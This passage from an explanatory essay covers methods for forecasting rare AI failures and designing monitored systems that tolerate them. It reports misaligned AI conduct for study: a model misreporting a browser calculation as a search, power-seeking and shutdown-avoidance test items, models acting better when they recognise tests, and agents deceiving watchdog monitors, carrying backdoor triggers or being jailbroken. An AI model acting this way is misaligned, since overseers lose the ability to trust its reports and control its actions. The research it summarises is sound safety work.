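The researchers first estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that it produces the behaviour. They can send the query many times and count, or calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer, which takes less computation. Even for a query that led only to refusals, the estimate shows how close it came to failure, much as a safety margin does for a car.

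They then convert each probability into a score,

score = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Next, they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it. Extreme value theory, which researchers also use to estimate collision rates from near misses, predicts such a line for the far end of many distributions. Finally, they extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

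If the line is straight, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In an invented example, testers send 1,000 queries and find that this factor is 2:

| Number of queries | −log₁₀ p of the riskiest query | p of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.00000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.01 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 | Forecast |
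| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.32 | Forecast |

The riskiest query in the test had a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but the riskiest of a million queries would produce it about a third of the time.

Many low-risk queries can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For several Claude models, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among up to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the true values. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

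The method also worked for multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to seek power or avoid a shutdown. On these questions, the forecast probability differed from the true one by 0.05 on average. But the deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests, and the test and deployment queries always came from the same source.

### How well the forecasts work on real conversations

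Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT chats. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested.

They explain that a small sample can lack a rare kind of prompt that deployment will contain. In another of their experiments, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A random sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, while 891 deployment prompts have a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the sample contains no attack, the line describes only the milder prompts, and nothing in the sample shows that it is wrong. Samples would often miss a rare kind of prompt if there were a heavy tail of such kinds. The forecast can also be wrong if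 the scores don't follow a straight line.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecasting error about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming less safe. Without safeguards in the training, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They have tried the method only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

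In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write it instead. They used the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these answers as forecasts, then measured the actual rates in real conversations with the new model after its release. Over three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

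For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. But among the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast for eight.

Williams and colleagues' largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Such differences are a serious difficulty in testing agents, because what agents do depends on the tools, files and websites they work with.

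The simulation's main advantage is realism, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. When GPT-5.2 was asked to distinguish tests from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

Counting failures is still unlikely to reveal very rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to about 3,000 failures per billion.

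Other researchers have adapted the sampling methods used for cars and drones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling, drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting them to estimate how often the original would give a harmful answer to the same query. This could greatly reduce the computation needed for the first step of the Anthropic method. But Schwarzer and Niekum warn that provoking many severe failures could itself be dangerous, even in a test. For an agent with access to real tools, that's a strong reason to run such tests only in isolation.

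Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use subset simulation to estimate how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive answers. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their program uses a second language model to turn random numbers into prompts, and the estimate depends on the choice of that second model. The results are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but they don't measure how often such answers occur in ordinary use.

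### Designing systems that tolerate a failure

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers can't rule out disastrous behavior by some AI system in a large population, because systems receive far more inputs in use than in evaluation and some rare combination of inputs may trigger it. Developers should therefore try to show that one system's failure won't cause a catastrophe.

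Clymer and colleagues compare rare failures to a brake cable that snaps so rarely that it never snaps in testing. Once many cars are on the road, some cable will snap. The carmaker can prepare by giving each wheel an independent brake, so the driver can still stop.

The equivalent for AI is an agent with other models, called watchdogs, that monitor its actions. A catastrophe requires the agent and all its watchdogs to fail at the same time. As with a car's main system and its guard, a shared blind spot can make this happen much more often than it would if their failures were independent.

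Clymer and colleagues recognise this problem and list several causes of shared failures. The models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, or the agent may deceive all the watchdogs. A user's jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, could affect both the agent and the watchdogs. Somebody could also have trained all the models to misbehave when they see a secret phrase, or the models could be pretending to be safe until they have a chance to act together.

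To address shared mistakes, they recommend training the watchdogs on different data, and say that developers can easily measure whether this works. That is true for common mistakes, but for very rare ones developers face the same difficulty that Butler and Finelli found with separately written programs. Developers must also retest the watchdogs after every change to the agent, as with monitor coverage in cars.

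Clymer and colleagues themselves call the arrangement of one agent and its watchdogs "particularly dubious" because the models share many inputs. They are more confident in large groups of such teams that check one another.

### When copies of one model fail together

Zhu ran an identical prompt three times in each of 192 cases, and the model chose the same action all three times in 178 of them. This suggests that taking a majority vote among copies of the same model would rarely correct a mistake.

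Giving the copies different roles did not make them reliable checks on one another either. In 219 cases, the coordinator recommended acting without checking, and the executor broke the rule in 218 of them. When Zhu replaced the recommendation with neutral text, the executor broke the rule in only 21 of the same cases. None of the teams mixed models, so the study can't show whether an executor running a different model from the coordinator's would have resisted the advice.

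Zhu had not told these executors to check the requirements before acting. In a smaller experiment that added this instruction, violations fell by 8.9 percentage points, about half the reduction from replacing the message with neutral text. Success on the harmless versions also fell by 8.9 points.

Models from different companies probably share fewer failures, but they may still share some. Wu and colleagues tested six agents that use models from six developers, and the agents almost never avoided vulnerabilities that depended on an unstated policy. If one of these models wrote code with such a vulnerability and another reviewed it, the reviewer might well miss it.

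Clymer and colleagues also recommend expanding deployment in small steps, so that developers notice when individual failures become more frequent. But they acknowledge that shared failures could cause a catastrophe without individual failures becoming more frequent first.

A layer that isn't a language model avoids many of these shared failures. In the refund case, the airline's software rejected the travel certificate regardless of what the agent had decided, but the rule about consent existed only in the agent's instructions. If the payment tool had also required a recorded confirmation of the payment method, the agent could not have used the gift card without asking. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of simple guard. It protects only against violations that someone has defined in code, so it would not have corrected the wrong departure time.
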